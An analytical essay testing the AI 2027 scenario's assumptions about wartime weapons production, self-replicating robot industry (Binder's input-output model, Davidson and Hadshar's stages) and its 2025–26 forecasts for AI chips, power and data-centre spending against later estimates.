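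War speeds up weapons deployment. The US military sent LUCAS, a long-range attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed, to the Middle East and used it in the 2026 war against Iran before mass production began. The Pentagon was still only planning mass production in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (2026). Commanders fielded what they could get from a small supplier. LUCAS was also a copy, so the Iranians had already done much of the design and testing.

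### Why shells and interceptors are slower

An artillery shell is one of the simplest weapons an army uses: a steel case, an explosive filling, a fuze and a propellant charge. Engineers settled the design decades ago, and the demand was obvious. Yet American output of the standard 155-millimetre shell rose from about 14,000 a month when Russia invaded Ukraine to only around 40,000 in mid-2025. The Army had aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025.

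Forging steel cases is easier to expand than making explosives and propellants, which come from chemical plants that few companies know how to run and that must stand well away from other buildings. The US stopped making TNT, a standard filling, in the 1980s and had to import it. Building a new explosives plant is slow for much the same reasons as building a fab, with the added difficulty that mistakes can kill people.

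At the 1.7-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for American and European shell production, a tenfold rise takes a little over four years. Armies already had these shells and knew how to use them, so that estimate doesn't include time for developing a new weapon or training troops.

Interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, are harder still. Each one needs a solid-fuel rocket motor, whose propellant is cast as a single block and must cure slowly without cracking, and a seeker that can find a target moving at several times the speed of sound. In January 2026, Lockheed Martin announced a seven-year agreement to raise annual output of its PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, from about 600 to 2,000.

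The Iran war then depleted US missile interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the US has lost one-half to two-thirds of them since June 2025, Defense Daily reported. Restoring the stock would mean doubling or tripling what is left, and the replacements would compete for the same motors and seekers as missiles meant to expand the arsenal. A country can therefore enter an arms race with fewer of its most important weapons than it had two years earlier.

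Testing is also far more expensive for missiles than for drones. The 120 drones that each company supplied for the second Gauntlet would cost about $600,000 at the programme's price, while a single PAC-3 MSE costs around $4 million. Drone makers can afford to lose hundreds of aircraft while they learn, but missile engineers get only a handful of flight tests. Each test needs a target missile, a cleared range and months of preparation, and engineers can't run the next one until they understand the results of the last.

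### What superintelligence could shorten

The scenario is most convincing on weapons design. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has been thinking for six months at about 200 times human speed, which Kokotajlo and colleagues count as a century of work. Even ten years of human engineering would be enough to design most of the physical weapons they mention. That much design work would also help with Willow Run's problems, because planners could design the product and the production line together, choose parts that are easy to get, and put as much as possible of what has to change into software. For example, a software update could get a drone past new jammers without new dies.

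AI could also save a lot of training time. The Army is short of squad pilots because a person has to steer each FPV drone. The small attack drones in *AI 2027* steer themselves, so soldiers would only have to learn how and when to launch them. Commanders would still have to trust the drones, and the scenario covers this in one sentence, in which the generals fear China enough to set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop.

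That is partly believable. Governments take risks in wartime that they wouldn't take in peacetime, and the quick use of LUCAS is a small example. But commanders have practical as well as ethical reasons for caution. A commander who hasn't seen a weapon work in realistic trials doesn't know how many to send, how close his own troops can safely be or what to do when it fails. AI advisers could answer those questions quickly, but he would have to trust their answers.

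Simulation would reduce the number of physical trials but not eliminate them. In the scenario's other ending, in which the leading company slows down, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that superintelligent robot designers still need real-world experiments, though far fewer than human experts would. Weapons pose a problem that factory robots don't, because the enemy is also a superintelligence and keeps its countermeasures secret. Neither side can simulate a jammer it has never seen, but each can build a range of plausible jammers and test against all of them, which takes hardware and time.

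The slowdown ending also includes the main objection, that the "bottleneck is physical". Companies have to buy and assemble equipment, and factories have to make and ship machines. Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that superintelligences would manage the whole process, guiding every worker by phone and tracking every supplier at once. They admit that this conversion would be faster than any in history. In support, they cite a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the normal time, though they take it "with a massive grain of salt". By Epoch AI's figures, xAI built Colossus only three to six times faster than normal.

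Special zones and wartime urgency would remove other delays, such as environmental permits, competitive bidding and slow contracts. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon starts buying more from the fictional leading company in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow it down, and in the race ending it takes an emergency to remove them. Drone Dominance is decent evidence that officials can cut such delays when they want to, since the first orders came about four months after the request to industry.

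The parts shortage that followed suggests that urgency alone can't remove supply limits. A zone could waive the ban on Chinese components, but American weapons would then depend on the country they were meant to fight. To avoid that, a superintelligence would have to build the missing factories for motors, batteries, sensors and explosives, which would compete with the robot factories for machine tools and power connections.

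Willow Run gives a rough idea of how the dates might move. Suppose a zone begins converting a plant in mid-2028 and the weapon is ready for production immediately.

| Speed compared with Willow Run's 40 months | Time to full output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40 months | Late 2031 |
| Twice as fast | 20 months | Early 2030 |
| Three times as fast, the scenario's assumption as Alexander describes it | 13 months | Mid-2029 |
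| Five times as fast, Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess | 8 months | Early 2029 |

Moving twice as fast as Ford seems reasonable for a plant that already exists, since Ford had to build his and AI planners would avoid many of his design changes. Moving three or five times as fast would require suppliers to speed up as much as the plant, and the drone makers' experience in 2026 suggests they wouldn't.

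How far the scenario's 2029 arsenal is from possible depends on the weapon:

| Weapon in *AI 2027* | Closest existing record | Main obstacle | Plausible in large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for intelligence, command and hacking | Software on existing computers | Commanders' trust and access to secret systems | 2028 |
| Small self-steering attack drones | Ukraine's FPV drones, Drone Dominance | Parts made outside China | 2029 |
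| Undersea drones that follow submarines | Just over 100 unmanned boats and submarines sent to the Middle East in 2026 | Sea trials and production | 2030 or later |
| Insect-sized drones that poison soldiers | None in service | Batteries, tiny motors, entirely new factories | 2030s, if at all |
| New long-range missiles and interceptors | PAC-3 MSE | Rocket motors and flight tests | Early 2030s |

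The dates in the last column are rough judgements that assume superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and makes physical work about twice as fast. The date for the undersea drones is the hardest to estimate. The scenario suggests that a few thousand would be enough, which is 20 or 30 times what the Pentagon sent to the Middle East in a year but tiny compared with wartime aircraft production. But the drones would have to find and follow submarines built to avoid detection, and a navy would want to see them do that for months before relying on them to threaten an enemy's nuclear forces.

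## Models of an industry that builds itself

A company that opens a second factory needs a second workforce, and its suppliers of parts, steel and electricity need more workers too. Machines can be built much faster than the workforce can grow, which is a large part of why the world economy takes about twenty years to double. If AI and robots did all the work, that limit would disappear. Mines, steel mills, power plants and factories could produce more of one another, and industry would grow as fast as it could copy itself. Forecasters call this an industrial explosion. In the best-known estimates, each copy takes around a year.

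A quantity that doubles every T years grows like this:

size after t years = starting size × 2^(t ÷ T)

If T is one year, the stock of self-copying machines grows 32-fold in five years and about a thousandfold in ten, but the effects could be hard to notice for a long time. Suppose the machines start out as a thousandth of an economy's capital (its buildings, machines and other equipment). After five years of yearly doubling, they equal about 3% of the ordinary economy's capital. They match it only in the tenth year, and by the twelfth they are four times as large. The date of an industrial explosion therefore depends on the starting stock as well as the doubling time.

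Some researchers quote a yearly growth rate g instead of a doubling time. With continuous compounding, the doubling time T is 0.69 ÷ g years, so a rate of 0.6 a year means doubling about every 14 months.

### Weighing a car factory

The one-year doubling time in *AI 2027* rests mainly on the claim that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland work this out from Tesla's plant in Shanghai:

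1. The Empire State Building has 2.77 million square feet of floor and weighs 365,000 tons, or about 0.13 tons a square foot.
2. At that density, the Shanghai plant's 4.5 million square feet would weigh about 590,000 tons. The real figure is probably lower, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports.
3. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, which is 1.5 million tons.

By this calculation, the plant makes its own weight in cars in under five months. But the calculation covers only the assembly plant. A self-copying economy would also have to copy the steel mills, battery plants, mines and power stations that supply it, and a ton of machine tools takes far more work to make than a ton of car. The difference between five months and a year allows some extra time for this, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't calculate how much is needed.

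They also think doubling times could fall well below a year in the long run. Insects and plants can double in weeks and bacteria in hours, and superintelligent designers might eventually create industry that grows as fast. That is decent evidence about what physics allows, but it has little bearing on 2029, since nobody knows how to run an economy on anything like algae. The story itself has a more modest speedup of about thirtyfold over a few years, which would cut the doubling time from today's twenty years to seven or eight months.

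### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar call their Forethought study a rough research note. They divide the explosion into stages in which AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the factories and build more robots, and eventually very small machines build things much faster than large ones could.

AI-directed human labour needs little hardware beyond phones or sensors. Davidson and Hadshar think it could double the output of individual workers, and that better-run firms could triple output. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work might double output again. Together these gains would multiply output by twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about ten.

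A tenfold gain looks too high to happen quickly. A worker who assembles parts twice as fast needs twice as many parts, which somebody has to make. Binder, whose own model comes next, also uses a far smaller figure for better management than the 200% that Davidson and Hadshar allow. He cites US government data in which a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. He assumes that AI could close roughly a third of that gap, which would raise output by about 17%.

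Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time for the robot stage in two ways. One is to divide the value of a factory's capital by the value of what it makes in a year. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about two years to make as much capital as they use. Factories running day and night under very capable AI managers could probably do it in a year or less.

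The other is to ask how soon a robot would pay for itself:

1. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year.
2. A robot that works three shifts, at twice the average worker's pace, does $240,000 worth of work.
3. If it costs $100,000, it earns its price back in five months.

That price assumes that the factory that made the robot already exists and will last many years. A robot population that doubled every few months would need new factories just as often, and builders would have to finish them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to one or two years to allow for this, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. They put less weight on this method. In their main text they settle on a doubling time of about a year, but they end the appendix with "on the order of a few years", which is closer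 to the two years that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have taken to double.

After that, the pace increases. Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and if a robot takes half as much work to build, the number of robots can double twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot numbers to double between one and five times before the work per robot halves, and the figure for the whole economy is about three. At that rate, if the first doubling took a year, robot numbers would double three times in three years, three more times in the next 18 months and another three in the nine months after that, a 512-fold increase in a little over five years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest a final limit of days or weeks per doubling, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. This part of the estimate is the weakest, because it assumes that the cost of machine tools, mines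 and power plants would keep falling along with the cost of robots.

### Binder's input-output model

The most detailed estimate uses official statistics and comes from Binder (2026), a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, he asks what would happen if AI could do any job a person can but nobody invented anything else. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the full method.

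His data are input-output tables, in which statisticians list what every industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s and used them in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. American military planners then adopted the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. Binder uses the 2017 US tables, which cover 402 industries, and proceeds like this:

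1. He works out which ingredients each industry buys to make a dollar of output. For aluminium these include electricity, ore and machining.
2. He adds the buildings and equipment that the industry needs for each dollar of yearly output, and the share that wears out every year. Roads and water systems count too.
3. He replaces the workers. A $30,000 robot working around the clock does the physical work of about four people, and a $425,000 server with eight AI chips does the thinking for about 130.
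4. He assumes that industry reinvests everything it makes, and looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest while still supplying all of one another's needs.

An economy with a single industry shows how the last step works. Suppose a dollar of output uses up 50 cents of ingredients and 5 cents of replacement parts, and that making a dollar of output every year takes 75 cents of capital. If the remaining 45 cents all goes into new capital, the economy grows by 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60% a year. With hundreds of industries, each of those numbers becomes a large table, but the computer solves the same equation. The resulting rate is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it.

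The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in months. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Factories run as they do now | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
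| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. Tables for 18 other industrial countries give similar results, so the findings aren't specific to the US.

In the fastest-growing mix, machinery rises from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%, while robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%. Binder concludes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't slow growth significantly. But in his own figures, with factories running day and night, it lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast, though cheap robots matter more than he suggests.

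Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect because builders spend money throughout a project, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. In Binder's calculation, the economy would double in about a year and a half even if every building took four years to build, which is longer than a typical chip fab takes to reach production.

### Why the first doubling is the slowest

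All these doubling times describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no country has one. The US, for example, makes many consumer goods and services but comparatively few machine tools. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how long it would take to shift an economy like that to the right mix.

He begins with a simple case. Investors put a share s of each year's output into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. If capital is worth k times a year's output, the new sector matches the old economy after

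t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + g × k ÷ s) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. About 13% of American output goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder finds that putting all of it into the automated sector would double total output in about five years. At 0.1% it would take about twelve. Growth of 0.6 a year and capital worth three years' output give nearly the same answers, four and a half years and twelve and a half. Investors could therefore cut their spending by more than 99% and delay the doubling by only about eight years, because the automated sector soon supplies most of its own growth.

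The detailed version of the model tracks 71 sectors and holds living standards at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the country makes so little of them that it can quickly divert materials and labour to them. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential sectors because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses them to measure the size of the whole economy.

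| Conditions | Years until energy output doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Day-and-night operation, no delays, everything beyond present consumption reinvested | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Half-year delays, 50% of output invested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| One-year delays, 30% of output invested | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Doubling American electricity generation in four years means adding about 120 GW of round-the-clock output every year, on average, starting when automation arrives. That is six to eight times the firm capacity that Patel's company expects the US to add each year this decade, and more than twice the coal and gas capacity China added in 2024.

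Binder also tests the idea in *AI 2027* that the robot economy could grow faster at first by cannibalising the human economy's old machinery. His model lets the planner tear down existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts, but this saves a few months at most. Most capital is needed to make things people need, and much of the rest is housing, which can't help build factories. Kokotajlo and colleagues also count on buying materials from the human economy, which Binder's model allows from the start.

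If full automation arrived in December 2027, energy output in Binder's middle case would double by spring 2032 and quadruple by mid-2034. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean by early 2030. The scenario's one-year doubling time is therefore much better supported than its date for a huge robot economy.

### Better technology and older factories

Binder assumed fixed technology to be conservative, but a superintelligence would improve it. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he relaxes this assumption, using only methods that already exist or once did. Factories without people don't need offices, canteens, payroll systems or driver's cabs. Machines don't need to last thirty years if the economy will be a thousand times larger in ten, so they can be cheaper and flimsier.

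The most surprising gain comes from using older production methods. The growth rate that American production methods could support has more than halved since 1947, because companies kept replacing workers with expensive machinery. If robots made labour cheap again, labour-intensive methods from the 1940s would be attractive, so Binder lets his model choose the best method from five different years. Together, these changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

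With growth of 1.5 a year, the automated sector matches the old economy under the simple formula after about two and a half years instead of four and a half. Starting from December 2027, that would be mid-2030, fairly close to the date in *AI 2027*. But the formula leaves out construction delays, and planners would have to use the faster methods from the start. Reviving a 1947 steel mill would take time because nobody still makes the equipment. Binder is also unsure about most of the gains. He is most confident in the savings from removing people, which alone give a doubling time of nine or ten months.

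### Inputs that averages hide

An input-output table treats everything an industry makes as one product, so its averages can hide a shortage of a single part. Its ratios also come from a year when nobody was trying to grow quickly. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised this problem about advanced chips, and one thought that doubling chip production every year with current technology could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that builders can make up for long lead times by starting more factories. But he said he hadn't looked in detail and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector.

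Binder's figures suggest that the number of chips might not be a problem at first. With one eight-chip server for every 130 workers, replacing all of the roughly 160 million American workers would take about 10 million H100e, a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2027 in Dean's forecast. But the estimate of how much computing matches a human brain, which Binder takes from another researcher, could be a hundred times too high or too low. If AI workers needed a hundred times as much computing, they would use a billion H100e, and chip production would limit the pace for years.

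A more serious omission is that Binder's detailed estimates of delays count how long a turbine or transformer takes to make but not how long a customer waits for one. This is reasonable once an economy has been expanding its turbine factories for several years, but much too optimistic for the first few years, because buyers of gas turbines already wait three or four years and an investment boom would lengthen the queue. Kokotajlo and colleagues would answer that superintelligent managers could expand those factories quickly too, but the record of toolmakers and drone suppliers gives little reason to expect it within months.

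Raw materials look like a smaller problem. Mining is about 1% of output, so even much higher mining costs would barely slow the rest of the economy. Binder estimates that copper mines would need about twice as much capital per ton in an economy five times as large, and that manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium. Oil is the exception, because quadrupling the economy would use up most of what is left. Coal and gas would last longer but do enormous damage to the climate. Switching to solar power and batteries with today's methods would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18. One reader objected that the four hours of battery storage in this estimate would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

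In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explores how good solar power could become by designing a very thin, short-lived system of panels, cables and batteries that could produce enough energy to double itself every ten days to a month. He allows for decades of engineering progress and warns that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might hold growth back instead. His work supports the long-run speeds that Davidson and Hadshar describe, but only for energy.

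### Economists' objections

Most economists expect AI to have much smaller effects. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu has estimated that it will add roughly 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate essentially freezes AI at its 2023 abilities, and he argues that predicting slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen. He has a point, but he assumes full automation without showing that it is coming. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, made the same criticism, writing that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

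Binder argues that AI could automate physical work because any AI that can do every remote job can also steer a machine by remote control. People have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s, including handling radioactive material and building undersea structures. But people steering robot arms also do many small things that current robots can't do reliably, such as noticing that a part has slipped. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether better software would be enough to fix this, and the answer could move the start of the explosion by ten years or more.

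Growth theorists derive fast growth in a different way. In standard models, output depends on labour, capital and ideas, and labour is the only one that investors can't buy more of as the economy grows. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that when AI supplies the labour, doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, because the extra researchers also find better ways of doing things, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI calls growth "explosive" when it reaches 30% a year, ten times today's rate in rich countries, and gives this about an even chance of happening this century. At that rate, output would double about every two and a half years, more slowly than in Binder's mature economy.

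Some critics of these models expect a great deal of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* questions the theory behind the models but still forecasts an "intelligence explosion" and a large acceleration in technology. Its growth forecasts are orders of magnitude lower than the models'. Part of this dispute does not affect Binder's calculation, because it requires no new ideas. If research became much harder, factories could still copy themselves with existing methods.

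Some jobs may resist automation. Epoch AI and Binder reach different but compatible conclusions about how much that matters, because they consider different shares of the work. Epoch AI thinks growth might never become explosive if AI couldn't do a quarter of all tasks and the rest of the economy depended heavily on them. Binder thinks one task in twenty would hardly matter at first, because workers displaced from other jobs could do it. If people must do a fraction f of the work, production can grow about 1 ÷ f times before the country runs out of workers, which is 20-fold for one task in twenty but only fourfold for a quarter. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so by Binder's timetable the shortage would appear after six or seven years. It would come sooner if displaced office workers couldn't learn the remaining jobs or wouldn't move to where the factories are.

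Demand might also run out. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers replied that governments could put any amount of output into an arms race. Binder argues that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three doublings. Further doublings would need some other purpose, such as weapons, space travel or more factories.

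Binder's transition model also assumes one planner who knows every industry's needs and always invests in the right place. Real investors would order too many of some machines and too few of others. A superintelligence could probably plan steel and electricity production as well as the model's planner. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* doubted that it could know people's preferences as well, because people reveal what they want and are willing to do through prices, and an outsider can't calculate that. This limit would matter little for copying steel mills, but more once people have to choose between factories and houses.

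Governments could also ban such an industry. Binder thinks a ban wouldn't last, because robots could work almost anywhere and any state or country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. Epoch AI considers regulation one of the strongest objections but doubts that it could hold back AI permanently. In the first years a ban would be easier to enforce than Binder suggests, since the automated economy would need advanced chips and only one company makes the machines that print them. But controls need not prevent fast growth. The AI Futures Project's Plan A combines strict controls with yearly doublings.

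### The first robots

Ordinary factories must first build the initial generation of robots with parts from ordinary suppliers. Binder starts his calculation with a mature automated economy and acknowledges that the early period would take extra time. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, so the price of physical goods would rise at first and more people would work in factories. In his model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. He is somewhat reassured that Epoch AI's estimates of robot production are broadly similar, once he allows for an initial delay while the first robot factories open.

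That delay could be long, since the present supply of precision gears is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and the US imports many of the machines and parts it would need. Binder assumes that trade stays at today's level and that American industry makes everything extra at home. A year or two of preparation before his timetable starts seems plausible with human-level AI, and perhaps less with superintelligence. Counting from December 2027, that would put the first doubling of energy output at about 2033 or 2034, although AI might become dangerous before then.

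## Forecasts checked against what happened

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 are easier to check than models of self-building industry, which nobody can test until robots start building factories. *AI 2027*, published twenty months ago, gave yearly figures for chips, spending and power, and analysts now have estimates of what companies bought and built.

### How to grade a scenario

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a four-step method. Forecasters write a detailed story and wait. They then check whether events are roughly following the story and, if so, estimate the pace, which is 1 if events are on schedule and 0.5 if they are moving half as fast. They speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match.

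Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI had reached that valuation by October, so the growth took about six months instead of the forecast two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
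| Leading company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of the year | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Growth of computing power | 2.25-fold a year | Mostly on pace |

Overall, the group estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast. It judged that most of its other predictions were on schedule, such as AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but often failed in practice. One exception was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario but, the group thinks, two months at most in reality.

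The 65% figure depends heavily on how the group averaged its results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. The group instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives 58–66%. If the seven computing predictions were exactly on schedule and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, ran at half speed, the plain average would be 73% and the category average 60%.

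The group preferred the lower number because it is most uncertain about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing, which benchmarks measure more directly than chip counts do. That choice is sensible for predicting superintelligence, and the group used the result to push its dates back. But 65% is the wrong number to apply to chips and data centres, which were doing better than the average.

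Forecasters who grade themselves also decide what counts as their prediction. METR measures AI's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate. For the 80% time horizon, the AI Futures Project calculated a pace of 1.04 against a typical run of its April 2025 model. Against the curve it had published, which contained an error, the pace was 0.66. An outside grader might well have used the published curve. A reader also asked how the group could grade its prediction about the leading company's lead without saying which company was ahead.

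To its credit, the group published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and chose a headline result that makes its forecasts look worse than the plain average does. It also admitted that some of its correct predictions were easy because they were already true when the scenario came out.

### Chip sales since 2025

The February grades cover only 2025, but Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales make it possible to go further. Epoch AI bases them on company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories, and most of its estimates for a particular chip could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

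Dean's starting point of about 10 million H100e worldwide in March 2025 was right. The sales that Epoch AI lists up to that month add up to 9.6 million. Companies sold another 7 million over the next six months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at roughly 20 million by the end of the year, so about 13 million were sold in 2025, compared with Dean's figure of 11 million.

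Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of all chips sold grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. That is an increase from about 12.6 million H100e to about 33 million, so companies bought roughly 13 million H100e in the first half of 2026. If they bought the same amount in the second half, the year's sales would be about 26 million, slightly above Dean's forecast.

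They probably bought more. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, sales in 2026 would be about 33 million.

| H100e | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates, extended at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sold in 2025 | 11 million | 13 million |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Sold in 2026 | 25 million | 26–33 million |
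| Sold in 2027 | 60 million | 65–82 million |
| Total at the end of 2027 | 100 million | 111–135 million |

The 2027 figures assume that growth continues at the same rate, but Epoch AI sees some signs that it is already slowing. The evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown could be a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which hadn't appeared in the company's sales by July. Google's chips show no such lull, since the total computing power of those shipped by Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

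Dean's forecast of 100 million H100e by the end of 2027 requires sales that year to be only 1.4 to 2.1 times those of 2026, so it could come true even if growth slows from its recent 2.5-fold rate. Shortages of memory and wafers make a slowdown quite possible, but it would have to be sharp to delay the date far into 2028.

The result also depends on whether a chip counts when it is sold or when it is running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to install, and about 12 million if they take two. Both figures are somewhat below Dean's 18 million. With a one-quarter lag, the world would have been almost exactly on his schedule by mid-2026. If sold chips count, the world had covered 18 months of the scenario in the 15 months since March 2025, a pace of 1.2. The difference is smaller than the error in the estimates, so they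 don't support a more precise verdict than "on pace".

Growth rates for AI chips are easy to misquote. An older fit by Epoch AI gives 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022, because it includes the surge of 2023, when sales grew about sixfold. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the number of AI chips would double every nine months and reach 200 million by the end of 2028. But nine months is the doubling time for the chips' combined computing power. The number of chips grows more slowly, because a new chip has several times the power of an old one.

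H100e also understates how much more useful the hardware has become for running AI agents, which depends on memory as much as on calculating speed. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to a Russian news article, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A recent Nvidia chip, the GB300, should handle eight times as much agent work as the older H200, although it does only about 2.5 times as many calculations. These figures are calculated, and a test on one real model reached only about half the predicted speed. But since *AI 2027* depends on a company running hundreds of thousands of AI researchers at once, this growth supports the scenario.

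### Why the power figures differ by a factor of two

Power appears to have exceeded Dean's forecast by much more than the number of chips did. Later estimates for the end of 2025 are about 30 GW, twice his figure, while his chip count was only about a tenth too low. He mainly underestimated how much power each chip needs once it is installed in a data center.

Dean allowed 1,000 watts for an H100 rated at 700 watts and 1,700 for a B200 rated at 1,200, or about 1.4 times each chip's rated power. Epoch AI says that a whole site typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, because of servers, networking and cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the first 15 million H100 equivalents would need over 10 GW for the chips alone. At the same ratio, 20 million would need about 13 GW for the chips, or 27 GW for the whole site.

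OpenAI's own figures suggest a slightly lower total. The company had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100e. At that rate, about 1,100 watts per H100e, 20 million would need 22 GW. OpenAI's chips are probably newer and more efficient than average, so the true figure may be higher, but Dean's 15 GW was too low either way.

Dean forecast that power would roughly double every year, much as the IEA's satellite data showed. Growth rates are a fairer comparison than total gigawatts because his starting point was low. That accounts for most of the roughly one-year lead that builders appear to have over his forecast in total gigawatts. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth in the Europe 2031 forecast, 30 GW becomes 66 GW by the end of 2026, more than the 62 GW that Dean expected a year later.

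However, the low starting point affects the forecast for 2027. Dean's estimate for the newest chips looks about right. He allowed about 3,300 watts for each Rubin chip, while *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), assumes 3,000 watts plus a fifth for cooling and other overheads, or 3,600. His 2027 chips would therefore still need about 33 GW, which brings the total to nearly 100 GW at the end of 2027 when added to the 66 GW. If the chips arrive on schedule, the total power needed will be over 50% more than *AI 2027* describes, and some chips may have to wait for power.

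The leading company's own totals came out closer:

| Leading AI company | Forecast | Actual or latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, end of 2025 | 2.5 million H100e | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Power, end of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW (OpenAI) |
| Power, end of 2026 | 6 GW | 5–6 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Power, end of 2027 | About 10 GW | "Low double-digit" GW, by OpenAI's internal forecast |

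The 2.5 million figure comes from the story. Dean's supplement gives the leading company about 9% of 18 million H100e in late 2025, or 1.6 million, which is much closer to what happened. But the single network of linked campuses in the story wasn't built, as OpenAI rents its computing from several providers.

### Spending and who pays for it

Dean expected companies to spend $400 billion on AI data centres in 2025 and $600 billion in 2026. Arnold put the capital spending of the 14 largest listed data-centre operators at a little under $450 billion in 2025 and expected close to $750 billion in 2026. Arnold's totals include investment unrelated to AI but leave out smaller builders. Lee and Greenbaum start from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, add the cost of other chips, buildings and power plants, and get $765 billion for 2026. Both 2026 estimates are about a quarter higher than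 Dean's forecast.

Spending would have to grow by about a third in 2027, half the 2026 rate, to reach his $1 trillion. Analysts seem to expect at least that. Between August 2025 and February 2026, they raised their forecasts of the 14 operators' 2027 spending by 56%.

Spending doesn't all become computing power in the same year, though. In the Patel interview, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the $600 billion the four biggest companies planned to spend in 2026 would rent nearly 50 GW for a year. Companies weren't going to add that much in 2026, so a good part of the money must be for capacity that opens later. High spending in 2026 is therefore better evidence of how much capacity will open in 2027 and 2028 than of how much companies have already built.

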